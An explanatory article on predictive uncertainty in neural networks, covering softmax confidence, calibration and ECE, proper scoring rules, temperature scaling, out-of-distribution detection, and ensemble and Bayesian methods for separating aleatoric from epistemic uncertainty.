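# Predictive uncertainty in deep learning, and how it behaves far from the training data

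## How a neural network expresses uncertainty

Predictive uncertainty is the uncertainty attached to a single prediction, such as the diagnosis for one scan. A neural network, a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, can output a measure of this uncertainty alongside the prediction. This measure differs from the network's average accuracy. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the example of a patient who cares how reliable a test result is in her own case, while the test's accuracy figure describes patients in general. With a usable measure, a hospital can accept the network's predictions automatically in clear cases and send doubtful cases to a doctor. Research on computing and checking such measures is called uncertainty quantification.

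### From scores to probabilities

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) introduces the subject with one that sorts pictures into cat, chicken and dog. For each picture, the last layer of the network produces one raw score per class, called a logit. Logits can be negative, they can be larger than one, and they add up to nothing in particular, so they cannot serve as probabilities. The softmax function converts them:

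pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i, and the sum runs over all classes. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to one. The result is the predictive distribution, the set of probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers for one input. Suppose the logits for a picture are 2, 1 and 0.

| Class | Logit z | exp(z) | Probability p | −p ln p |
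|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 0.271 |
| Chicken | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | 0.344 |
| Dog | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | 0.217 |
| Sum | | 11.107 | 1.000 | 0.832 |

The confidence of this prediction is its largest probability, 0.665. Its entropy is the sum of the last column, 0.832 nats (the nat is the unit of entropy under natural logarithms). With three classes, entropy runs from 0, when one class has all the probability, to ln 3, about 1.099, when each class has a third. Higher confidence usually means lower entropy, but predictions with the same confidence can have different entropies. For example, the entropies of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) are 0.67 and 0.95, because the second spreads the remaining probability over two classes instead of one.

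The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 102, 101 and 100 would give the probabilities in the table. It is very sensitive to the size of those differences. Doubling the logits raises the confidence from 0.665 to 0.87, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 0.99995, without changing the order of the classes. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute many of classifiers' high-confidence errors to the fast growth of the exponential function.

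The formula does not guarantee that a network with a confidence of 0.9 is right nine times in ten. A network whose confidence matches its accuracy in this way, averaged over many cases, is called calibrated. Single predictions can be badly wrong even on data similar to the training data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two test photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, that the image classifier EfficientNet wrongly labelled "typewriter keyboard" and "stone wall" with confidences of 83 and 88 per cent.

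In regression, a network predicts a quantity, such as a price or a temperature. An ordinary regression network outputs one number and no measure of uncertainty. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) follows an older proposal in which the last layer outputs two numbers, a mean μ and a variance σ². Together these describe a bell curve over the possible answers, which corresponds to the list of class probabilities in a classifier. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures the uncertainty.

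### What training does to the probabilities

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss on a set of examples with known answers. Classifiers usually use the log loss, also called cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. For the picture in the table, the loss is −ln 0.665, or 0.41, if it shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a dog. The loss would be infinite if the network gave the correct class a probability of zero, so confident errors raise the loss far more than other errors do.

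The slope of the loss with respect to each logit equals the predicted probability minus the true label, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For a cat picture with the probabilities above, the slopes are −0.335, 0.245 and 0.090, so a training step pushes the cat logit up and the other two down. The push weakens as the prediction improves but never stops. *Dive into Deep Learning* notes that the loss reaches zero only when the correct class has a probability of exactly one, which no finite logits can produce.

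The regression network with two outputs has a log loss of its own. Up to a constant, it is

½ ln σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

where y is the observed answer. The second term penalises errors, and a large variance softens the penalty. The first term charges for the variance itself. Take a prediction that misses by 2 units. With a variance of 1 the loss is 2.00, with a variance of 4 it is 1.19, and with a variance of 100 it climbs back to 2.32. The minimum lies where the variance equals the squared error, which is 4 here. In this way the network can learn where answers scatter widely and where they do not, although no one ever gives it a correct value for the variance.

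A neural network computes its logits by passing the input through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant, and applies a fixed function to the result. A long-standing choice for that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as max(x, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without the bend at zero, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) explains that a ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Inside each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The outermost regions extend to infinity.

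### When the data change

All of this rests on an assumption, usually that the training examples and those that arrive later are independent draws from the same source. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed (IID). Under this assumption, developers can hold back some examples, test the network on them, and treat the result as an estimate of its future performance. Without some such assumption, results on data from one source are no basis for predictions about another.

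Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars on images from a game engine. The detector did very well on other images from the same engine but failed in a real car, because it had learned to recognize the single texture the engine used for every roadside. Shift can also be mild and gradual. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi et al., 2021) gives the example of plants, which look different after rain than after a drought. It also describes a more radical case, in which a network trained on cats and dogs receives a picture of a bird. The picture is valid but belongs to a different task, and the softmax will still divide all the probability between cat and dog.

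The bird is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning one drawn from a different source than the training data. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that earlier work had left the term undefined, and they gave a formal definition in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used set of tests for image classifiers. Roughly, a source is OOD if nearly all of its probability lies where the training source has practically none. They reserve the term for images whose correct label is not among the classifier's classes. If dog is one of the classes, a blurry photograph of a dog is not OOD. Its appearance has shifted, but a good classifier should still recognise the dog.

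Researchers sort OOD inputs into near and far. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, the near group in OpenOOD contains photographs of other kinds of object. The far group contains handwritten digits, house numbers, surface textures and scenery, which differ from the training images in both subject and basic visual statistics. For ImageNet, with its thousand varied classes, Zhang and colleagues found no clear way to sort by subject, so they sorted collections by how hard they were to detect with existing methods. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses this scheme. Near inputs are therefore harder to detect on ImageNet by construction.

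An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector can use an uncertainty score, such as entropy, and flag every input whose score exceeds a threshold. Researchers usually evaluate such a score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ordinary one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if two ordinary pictures have entropies of 0.2 and 0.6 and two OOD pictures have 0.5 and 0.9, the OOD picture has the higher entropy in three of the four possible pairs of one OOD and one ordinary picture, so the AUROC is 0.75.

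AUROC depends on how the scores are ranked, not on how high they are. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits. Its average confidence on the noise was 91 per cent, yet the AUROC was 0.90, because most real digits received even higher confidence. They also took a program trained to label parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* articles and ran it on tweets and weblogs. Confidence separated tweets from newswire with an AUROC of 0.80. For weblogs, which are closer in style to newswire, the AUROC was only 0.61.

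### Chance and ignorance

A prediction can be uncertain because the outcome is random or because the predictor knows too little. Uncertainty that remains even if the true relation between inputs and outputs is known is called aleatoric. For example, someone who knows that a coin is fair still cannot predict the next toss, however many times they have tossed it. Uncertainty that comes from not knowing the true relation is called epistemic. If a coin may be bent and nobody has ever tossed it, part of the uncertainty is about the coin's bias, and tossing it will reduce that part. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses a similar example and adds that a person who has tossed such a coin a thousand times knows its bias well, although each toss stays as random as before.

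Before the first toss, the probability of heads is 0.5 for both the fair coin and the coin of unknown bias, if every bias is equally plausible for the latter. The entropy is also the same for both, at ln 2, or 0.69 nats. After each coin lands heads three times in a row, the probability of heads is still 0.5 for the fair coin but 0.8 for the other. Because the two coins start with the same prediction, a single predictive distribution cannot show which kind of uncertainty lies behind it. Telling the two kinds apart requires more information, which can come, for instance, from comparing the predictions of several trained models.

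High epistemic uncertainty is a reason to collect more data or ask an expert, but neither will improve the forecast for a fair coin. The boundary between epistemic and irreducible uncertainty can shift with the description of the input. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two classes that overlap when each example has a single measurement and separate cleanly once a second is added, which removes uncertainty that had looked irreducible. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) treats the division as a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model and the features.

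### "Know when it does not know"

Interest in how these measures behave on unfamiliar inputs grew out of worries about safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda, argued that a model facing a new distribution should often perform well and should also detect "when it is performing badly", so that it can act cautiously or ask a person for help. It gives the example of speech recognition systems trained on clean recordings, which make many mistakes on noisy ones, often with high confidence. It also imagines a cleaning robot that has never encountered a pet and tries to wash one with soap. In the same year, Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that classifiers often "fail silently", so users of a medical system, for example, would have no reason to recheck a wrong answer given with high confidence.

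Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reasoned that a network tested on a completely different dataset should output high uncertainty, because those inputs would lie far from the training data. Hein and colleagues wrote that any classifier should, as a minimal requirement, make no high-confidence predictions far from that data. They noted that low confidence could activate redundant sensors in a car or prompt a doctor to check a diagnosis.

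In the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) teaches that epistemic uncertainty in particular should be low where training examples are dense and increase where they are sparse. He illustrates this with a network that has learned a sine curve from inputs between −π and π. Outside that range, its predictions go wrong, and the uncertainty band around them widens to signal the error.

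As inputs move away from the training data, under some suitable notion of distance, a classifier's confidence should fall towards that of an even split between the classes, its entropy should rise towards the maximum, and a regression network's variance should grow. But the log loss used in ordinary training is a sum over the training examples, so it places no direct constraint on the network's outputs for other inputs.

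## Calibration and scoring rules

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy over many cases. Researchers can check this on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, express this as an equation. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

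Here Ŷ is the predicted class, Y is the correct class and P̂ is the confidence. The vertical bar means "given that". For the classifier to be calibrated, a share p of the predictions it makes with confidence p must be correct. The classifier is overconfident if the share is smaller and underconfident if it is larger. The probability is taken over inputs and labels from one particular source, so the same network can be calibrated for one hospital's scans and overconfident for another's.

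This definition uses only the largest probability. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) also give a stricter definition that covers the whole predictive distribution. For example, if many pictures are given probabilities of 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for chicken and 0.1 for dog, 30 per cent of them should show chickens. Most studies, including theirs, test the weaker definition because it is more practical.

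### Expected calibration error

A confidence such as 0.8137 may occur only once in a test set, and a single prediction has no success rate. Researchers therefore sort predictions into bins of similar confidence. Within each bin they compare the accuracy, acc(Bₘ), with the average confidence, conf(Bₘ). The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

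ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. Suppose a classifier makes 60 predictions with confidence 0.9, 48 of them correct, and 40 with confidence 0.6, 24 of them correct.

| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 48 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 24 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
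| Sum | 100 | 72 | | | 0.06 |

The ECE is 0.06. A reliability diagram plots the same comparison, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. In this example, one point lies on the diagonal and the other below it, which indicates overconfidence. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may involve very few cases. For high-risk uses, they also report the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.1 here.

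The ECE depends on the choice of bins. Merging the two groups in the table leaves it at 0.06, because the average confidence is then 0.78 and the accuracy is 0.72. But if 28 of the 40 less confident predictions had been correct, that group would be underconfident by 0.1 and the other overconfident by 0.1. The ECE would then be 0.10 with two bins but 0.02 with one, because merging the groups makes the opposite errors mostly cancel.

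Very narrow bins instead make the ECE too high. Suppose the confidences in the table differ slightly in their later decimals, so that each of the 100 predictions can have its own bin. The accuracy in every bin is then either 0 or 1. At a confidence of 0.9, a correct prediction has a gap of 0.1 and a wrong one has a gap of 0.9. The ECE of the same 100 predictions is now 0.35, and even the perfectly calibrated group at 0.6 contributes to it.

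According to Minderer and colleagues, grouping predictions into bins always biases the estimate of expected calibration error (ECE) downwards, while small samples always bias it upwards, though less for more accurate models. In one comparison of related image classifiers, the more accurate ones looked better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins. Binning conventions also differ between studies. Guo and colleagues used 15 equal-width bins, whereas Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions. Small differences between ECE values from different studies therefore mean little.

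### Calibrated but useless

Suppose that 30 of 100 patients have a disease. Model A ignores the scans and gives every patient a 0.3 probability of disease. It always predicts "healthy" with confidence 0.7 and is right for 70 of the 100 patients, so its ECE is zero, but it cannot help a doctor decide whom to examine first. Model B gives 60 patients a probability of 0.1, and 6 of them have the disease. It gives the other 40 a probability of 0.6, and 24 of them have it. Model B is also perfectly calibrated, but it is far more useful because it separates patients at higher risk from those at lower risk.

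A classifier can be much less accurate than another but almost as well calibrated. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers of satellite and aerial images. Those built on networks pretrained on such images had an average accuracy of 0.847 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.034. A baseline that used random image features instead of learned ones had an accuracy of 0.739 and an ECE of 0.039.

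A better test has to reward a model for telling cases apart as well as for matching frequencies. The Brier score does both. It is the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ (pᵢₖ − yᵢₖ)²

Here pᵢₖ is the probability the model assigns to class k for input i, and yᵢₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The Brier score runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better. Model A has a score of 0.42 and model B has 0.30. Model B also has the lower log loss, at 0.46 compared with 0.61 for model A.

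### Why honest probabilities score best

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each combination of a forecast and an outcome. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2025) defines a rule as proper if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution of outcomes, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher expected penalty. The Brier score and the log loss are both strictly proper.

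Suppose a weather forecaster knows the chance of rain is 0.7. The table gives the expected penalty for several forecasts she could announce. The last column uses a simpler rule, the absolute error, which is one minus the probability she gave to what happened.

| Announced chance of rain | Brier score | Log loss | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
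| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | infinite | 0.30 |

A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 minimizes her expected Brier score or log loss by announcing 0.7. She would minimize her expected absolute error by announcing that rain is certain, so absolute error is not a proper scoring rule and rewards exaggeration.

The algebra for the Brier score is short. If the true probability is q and she announces p, the expected penalty is

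2q(1 − q) + 2(p − q)²

The first term does not depend on her forecast, and the second is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. For the log loss, the expected penalty is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q.

Every proper scoring rule splits in this way. Fishkov and colleagues call the first part the entropy of the rule, and for the log loss it is the ordinary entropy, 0.61 nats in this example. It measures the randomness of the outcome, so it corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty. The second part, the divergence, is the extra loss from a forecast that differs from the true distribution. They relate it to epistemic uncertainty, because a better model could remove it. Since nobody knows the true distribution, researchers can compute the total score on test data but can only estimate the two parts.

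### Forecasts of quantities

Researchers can also test the calibration of a regression network that outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. If the predicted distribution is a bell curve, the interval from μ − 1.645σ to μ + 1.645σ should contain the true answer 90 per cent of the time. The share of true answers that fall inside is the interval's coverage. If 164 of 200 true house prices fall inside their 90 per cent intervals, the coverage is 82 per cent and the intervals are too narrow. Repeating the test for 50, 80 and 95 per cent intervals gives the regression counterpart of a reliability diagram. Some methods, such as conformal prediction, construct intervals to reach a chosen coverage.

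Coverage has the same weakness as ECE. An estate agent could give every house the same interval, from the 5th to the 95th percentile of past prices. If the market stayed the same, coverage would be 90 per cent, but a buyer would learn nothing about a particular house from the interval.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is a strictly proper rule for quantities:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1[y ≤ t])² dt

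The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares F(t), the forecast probability that the answer is at most t, with a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the observed answer y. It is the squared difference between the two functions, integrated over all t. If the forecast puts all its probability on one number, the CRPS equals the absolute error.

For a bell-curve forecast whose mean is off by 2 units, the CRPS is 1.45 with a standard deviation of 1, 1.20 with a standard deviation of 2, and 2.50 with a standard deviation of 10. Like the log loss, the CRPS penalizes both too little and too much uncertainty. The two rules differ most on large errors. If the standard deviation is 1 and the mean is off by 10 units, the CRPS is 9.4 and the regression log loss, without its constant, is 50, so a single large error can dominate an average log loss.

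Fishkov and colleagues give an expected CRPS of σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, for a bell curve that matches the true distribution. The estate agent's forecast can therefore be calibrated and still score worse than a narrower one. If prices scatter around the overall average with a standard deviation of 100,000 dollars, a calibrated forecast from that average has an expected CRPS of about 56,000 dollars. For a network whose calibrated forecast has a standard deviation of 30,000 dollars, the expected CRPS is about 17,000 dollars.

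The squared error of the mean is proper but not strictly proper. It depends on the forecast only through its mean, so a forecast with the right mean gets the best possible expected score even if its variance is badly wrong.

### Temperature scaling

A developer can often repair poor calibration without retraining the network. Gillis and Trappenberg list temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed for this purpose, as the baseline method. It has four steps:

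1. Train the classifier as usual and then freeze its weights.
2. Run it on a few hundred or a few thousand labelled examples that it did not train on, and store the logits.
3. Choose a positive number T, the temperature. Divide all the stored logits by T, apply the softmax, and compute the average log loss. Adjust T until this loss is as low as possible.
4. Divide the logits of every future input by the same T before applying the softmax.

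A temperature above 1 shrinks the differences between logits and lowers the confidence. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the confidence from 0.665 to 0.51. A temperature below 1 raises the confidence. The order of the classes never changes, so the predicted classes and the accuracy stay the same. Guo and colleagues fitted the temperature in about ten iterations and a fraction of a second, because it is a single number.

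Suppose the 100 predictions from the ECE example come from a classifier with two classes. With temperature scaling, their log loss is lowest at a temperature of about 1.55. This lowers confidences of 0.9 to 0.80, which matches the accuracy of that group. It also lowers confidences of 0.6 to 0.56, although that group was already calibrated. The ECE falls from 0.06 to below 0.02 but not to zero, because a single temperature cannot correct the two groups independently.

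Platt scaling and matrix scaling are more flexible than temperature scaling. For two classes, Platt scaling multiplies the logit by one number and adds another, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes temperature scaling as the special case in which the added number is zero. With many classes, matrix scaling fits a weight for every pair of classes. This flexibility can make calibration worse when labelled examples are few. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling cut the ECE from 0.165 to 0.013, whereas matrix scaling raised it to 0.255.

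The method depends on the training data, the examples used to fit T, and the future inputs all coming from the same distribution.

### From overconfidence to a mixed picture

A 2005 study found that neural networks were well calibrated on tasks with two classes. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that newer networks were much more accurate but typically had an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10, mainly because they were overconfident.

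| Data | Network | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 0.165 | 0.013 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 0.046 | 0.008 |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 0.055 | 0.019 |
| News articles, 20 topics | Averaging network, 3 layers | 0.080 | 0.041 |

In further experiments, calibration got worse as networks became deeper or wider. It also got worse with batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network during training, and with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Guo and colleagues suggested a mechanism, without claiming to have established causes. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce the log loss further only by becoming more confident. In one training run, the test error fell from 29 to 27 per cent while the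 log loss on the test data got worse, so training had improved the choice of class at the expense of the probabilities.

The log loss is strictly proper, but as Minderer and colleagues explain, a proper loss guarantees calibration only at its minimum and with unlimited data. A real network is trained on a finite dataset, which it can overfit.

The trend that Guo and colleagues observed did not last. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Two recent designs, the Vision Transformer and the MLP-Mixer, were highly accurate and among the best calibrated. Neither uses convolutions, the small sliding filters of earlier image networks. The amount of pretraining data did not explain the difference. For one ResNet-based model, the ECE after temperature scaling stayed at 0.018 or 0.019 when the pretraining data increased 300-fold. Minderer and colleagues concluded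 that architecture was a major factor.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that several newer models were underconfident. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, classified 86.2 per cent of ImageNet test pictures correctly, against 81.8 per cent for a Vision Transformer, but its underconfidence gave it a much higher ECE, 0.094 against 0.038. After temperature scaling, ConvNeXt had the lower ECE, 0.016 against 0.021. On four sets of medical images, including chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, the convolutional networks, ConvNeXt among them, were better calibrated than the transformers even before temperature scaling.

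ConvNeXt was poorly calibrated on one kind of data and comparatively well calibrated on another, so architecture alone does not determine calibration. Hekler and colleagues list pretraining, data augmentation and regularisation as other possible influences, but did not separate their effects.

Underconfidence can also come from the way a model produces its scores. CLIP and SigLIP classify a picture by its similarity to a text description of each class. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) reports that their raw similarities give nearly uniform probabilities. The similarities lie between −1 and 1, so with 1,000 classes, even a similarity of 1 for one class and −1 for all the others gives a softmax confidence below 0.01. Dividing the similarities by a small temperature before the softmax corrects the scale.

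Methods meant to improve uncertainty estimates also differ widely in calibration. *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) compared ten methods on CIFAR-10, with three training runs each. Accuracies were all between 0.865 and 0.886, but ECE ranged from 0.010 to 0.094. The paper's own method, also called VOLTA, had the lowest ECE. It compares an image's features with one learned prototype per class and then applies temperature scaling. MC dropout, which averages several passes with random parts of the network switched off, was second at 0.019. SWAG, which averages networks sampled around the end point of training, had the highest ECE but a better Brier score than MC dropout (0.189 against 0.201). Proper scores such as the Brier score combine calibration with the ability to tell cases apart, so they can rank methods differently from ECE.

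VOLTA's lead may come partly from its starting features, which were taken from a network pretrained on ImageNet, while its competitors trained a small network from scratch. Ray and Srivastava's ablation is more instructive. They removed four additional training losses one at a time from a fuller version of the method, and the ECE stayed between 0.022 and 0.024 each time, with no statistically significant differences.

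These studies give no general rule for predicting a new network's calibration from its age, size or accuracy, so developers have to measure calibration on data from the intended use.

### An average over one source

Calibration is measured as an average over many predictions, so even a perfect result can hide opposite errors. Suppose that 100 patients all receive a confidence of 0.8 and 80 of the diagnoses are correct. The group might include 50 younger patients whose diagnoses are always right and 50 older patients whose diagnoses are right 60 per cent of the time. The classifier is then calibrated for the whole group but underconfident for the younger patients and overconfident for the older ones. A developer who knows the patients' ages can test the two groups separately. Calibration cannot be tested for a single patient, because one diagnosis is either right or wrong and provides no frequency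 to compare with 0.8.

The average also gives little weight to rare inputs and none to inputs that the source never produces. If one input in a thousand comes from an unusual region where the network is always wrong with a confidence of 1, those inputs add at most 0.001 to the ECE. Two networks that agree on every input from the source and differ completely elsewhere have identical ECEs, Brier scores and log losses. Calibration on the source is also a poor predictor of calibration after a shift. When Lehmann and colleagues added simulated clouds to their images, the ranking of networks by ECE was almost unrelated to the ranking on clear images.

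Calibration is impossible for some inputs. A classifier whose only classes are cat and dog must give a picture of a bird a confidence of at least 0.5, but it is always wrong about birds, so calibration would require a confidence of zero. It is more sensible to require that the classifier be more uncertain about birds than about cats and dogs.

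## Disagreement between models as a measure of ignorance

A single network's prediction does not show whether its uncertainty comes from noise in the data or from ignorance. If a network gives a scan a 0.5 probability of disease, it may have trained on many similar scans, half of which showed the disease, or on hardly any similar scans.

Comparing several networks can help to separate noise from ignorance. Suppose a developer trains four networks that fit the training data about equally well. If the data determine how likely disease is for this kind of scan, all four should give similar probabilities, even if those are close to 0.5. Otherwise the networks can give different probabilities, and their disagreement is a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

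### Averaging over plausible weights

The idea comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, p(w), which is a probability distribution over the weights w before any data arrive. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the training data D under each setting of the weights and rescales the result so that it sums to one. This gives the posterior, p(w | D), which favours weights that fit the data well. The prediction for a new input x is an average over all possible networks, weighted by the posterior:

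p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Statisticians call the result the posterior predictive distribution and the procedure Bayesian model averaging.

The integral is easy to compute for the coin of unknown bias. The only "weight" is the chance of heads, θ, and the prior is flat. After three heads in three tosses, the posterior density is 4θ³. The average of θ under this density is 0.8, the probability in the earlier example.

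Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network with millions of weights. Practical methods approximate it by averaging the predictions of a limited number of networks, M, and differ mainly in how they obtain those networks.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each step, which discourages units from relying on each other. Developers normally turn it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on. The network processes the same input perhaps 20 times, each time with different units switched off, and the 20 outputs are treated as if they came from 20 models. This requires no more training or memory than one ordinary network with dropout, but each prediction takes 20 passes instead of one.

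The random masks define a distribution over weights, a rough substitute for the posterior. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubted this interpretation, arguing that any sensible approximation to a posterior must depend on the training data, while developers may set the dropout rate without tuning it on those data. They found it more plausible to regard the passes as an ensemble of networks that share weights. Gillis and Trappenberg add that the dropout rate controls both the strength of regularisation during training and the size of the reported uncertainty.

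### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained independently from different random starting weights. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train every network on the whole dataset, in its own random order, with a proper scoring rule such as the log loss. The ensemble's prediction is the unweighted average of the networks' probabilities. The recommended default is five networks.

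An older way to make the members of an ensemble differ is to train each on a random resample of the data. A resample of the original size, drawn with replacement, contains only about 63 per cent of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their ensembles worse, and that random starting weights and shuffling the data produced enough variety. On ImageNet, a single network had an error rate of 22.2 per cent, an ensemble of five had 19.1 per cent and an ensemble of ten had 18.7 per cent. The log loss fell from 0.96 to 0.81 and then to 0.79, so most of the gain came from the first five networks.

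An ensemble of five networks needs five times the computation and storage of one, in training and in use, although the networks can run in parallel. Even so, Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, but caution that their lead narrows when the individual networks are properly calibrated. They attribute the ensembles' success to the many separate regions of weight space where a large network has a low loss. Networks trained from different starting weights end up in different regions and can compute different functions that fit the data equally well, whereas Monte Carlo dropout explores only the area around one solution.

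Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented their ensemble method as non-Bayesian. Bayesian model averaging assumes that one of the candidate models is true, and it gives more weight to the best candidate as data accumulate. An ensemble keeps weighting its members equally, which can be an advantage when none of them is true. Later work, reviewed by Gillis and Trappenberg, treats the ensemble as an approximation to the Bayesian average, with one sample from each of several regions.

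### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from a single trained network and fits a Gaussian, or bell curve, around its weights. Let L(w) be minus the logarithm of the posterior, up to a constant. This equals the log loss summed over the training examples, plus a penalty that represents the prior. Training looks for the weights ŵ at which L is lowest. The slope there is zero, so close to ŵ

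L(w) ≈ L(ŵ) + ½ (w − ŵ)ᵀ H (w − ŵ)

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply L curves in each direction. The posterior is proportional to exp(−L), and the exponential of a negative quadratic is a bell curve, here with centre ŵ and covariance H⁻¹. The bell curve is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply, because the data determine the weights closely there, and wide in directions where the loss is flat.

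Suppose a coin lands heads 80 times in 100 tosses. With a flat prior, L(θ) = −80 ln θ − 20 ln(1 − θ). This is lowest at θ = 0.8, where its second derivative is 625. The fitted bell curve has a variance of 1/625 and so a standard deviation of 0.04, very close to that of the exact posterior. After three heads in three tosses, the method fails because L is lowest at θ = 1, the edge of the possible range, where the slope is not zero.

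A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so practical versions simplify the matrix or cover only the last layer. They can turn an existing network into a Bayesian one without retraining. Predictions come from networks drawn at random from the bell curve, or from a formula that approximates their average. However, the bell curve describes only one solution, and the last-layer version treats the outputs of the earlier layers as certain.

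### Splitting the entropy

Each of these methods yields M predictive distributions for an input. Let pₘₖ be the probability that model m gives to class k, and let p̄ₖ be the average of these probabilities over the models. The entropy of the average is

H(p̄) = −Σₖ p̄ₖ ln p̄ₖ = −(1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘₖ ln p̄ₖ

The logarithm of p̄ₖ equals ln pₘₖ − ln(pₘₖ / p̄ₖ). Substituting this splits the sum into two parts:

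H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + (1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ ‖ p̄)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ), which is zero when the distributions p and q are identical and positive otherwise. The average divergence in the formula is the mutual information, so the total uncertainty, H(p̄), equals the average entropy of the individual models plus the mutual information. Researchers usually interpret the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty.

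The table applies the formula to sets of four models that choose between two classes.

| Probability of class 1 in each model | Average | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.562 | 0.527 | 0.035 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

If four models each give a probability of 0.5, they all predict that both outcomes are equally likely, and none of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between them. If two models give 0.99 and two give 0.01, the average prediction is still 0.5, but nearly all of the uncertainty comes from disagreement.

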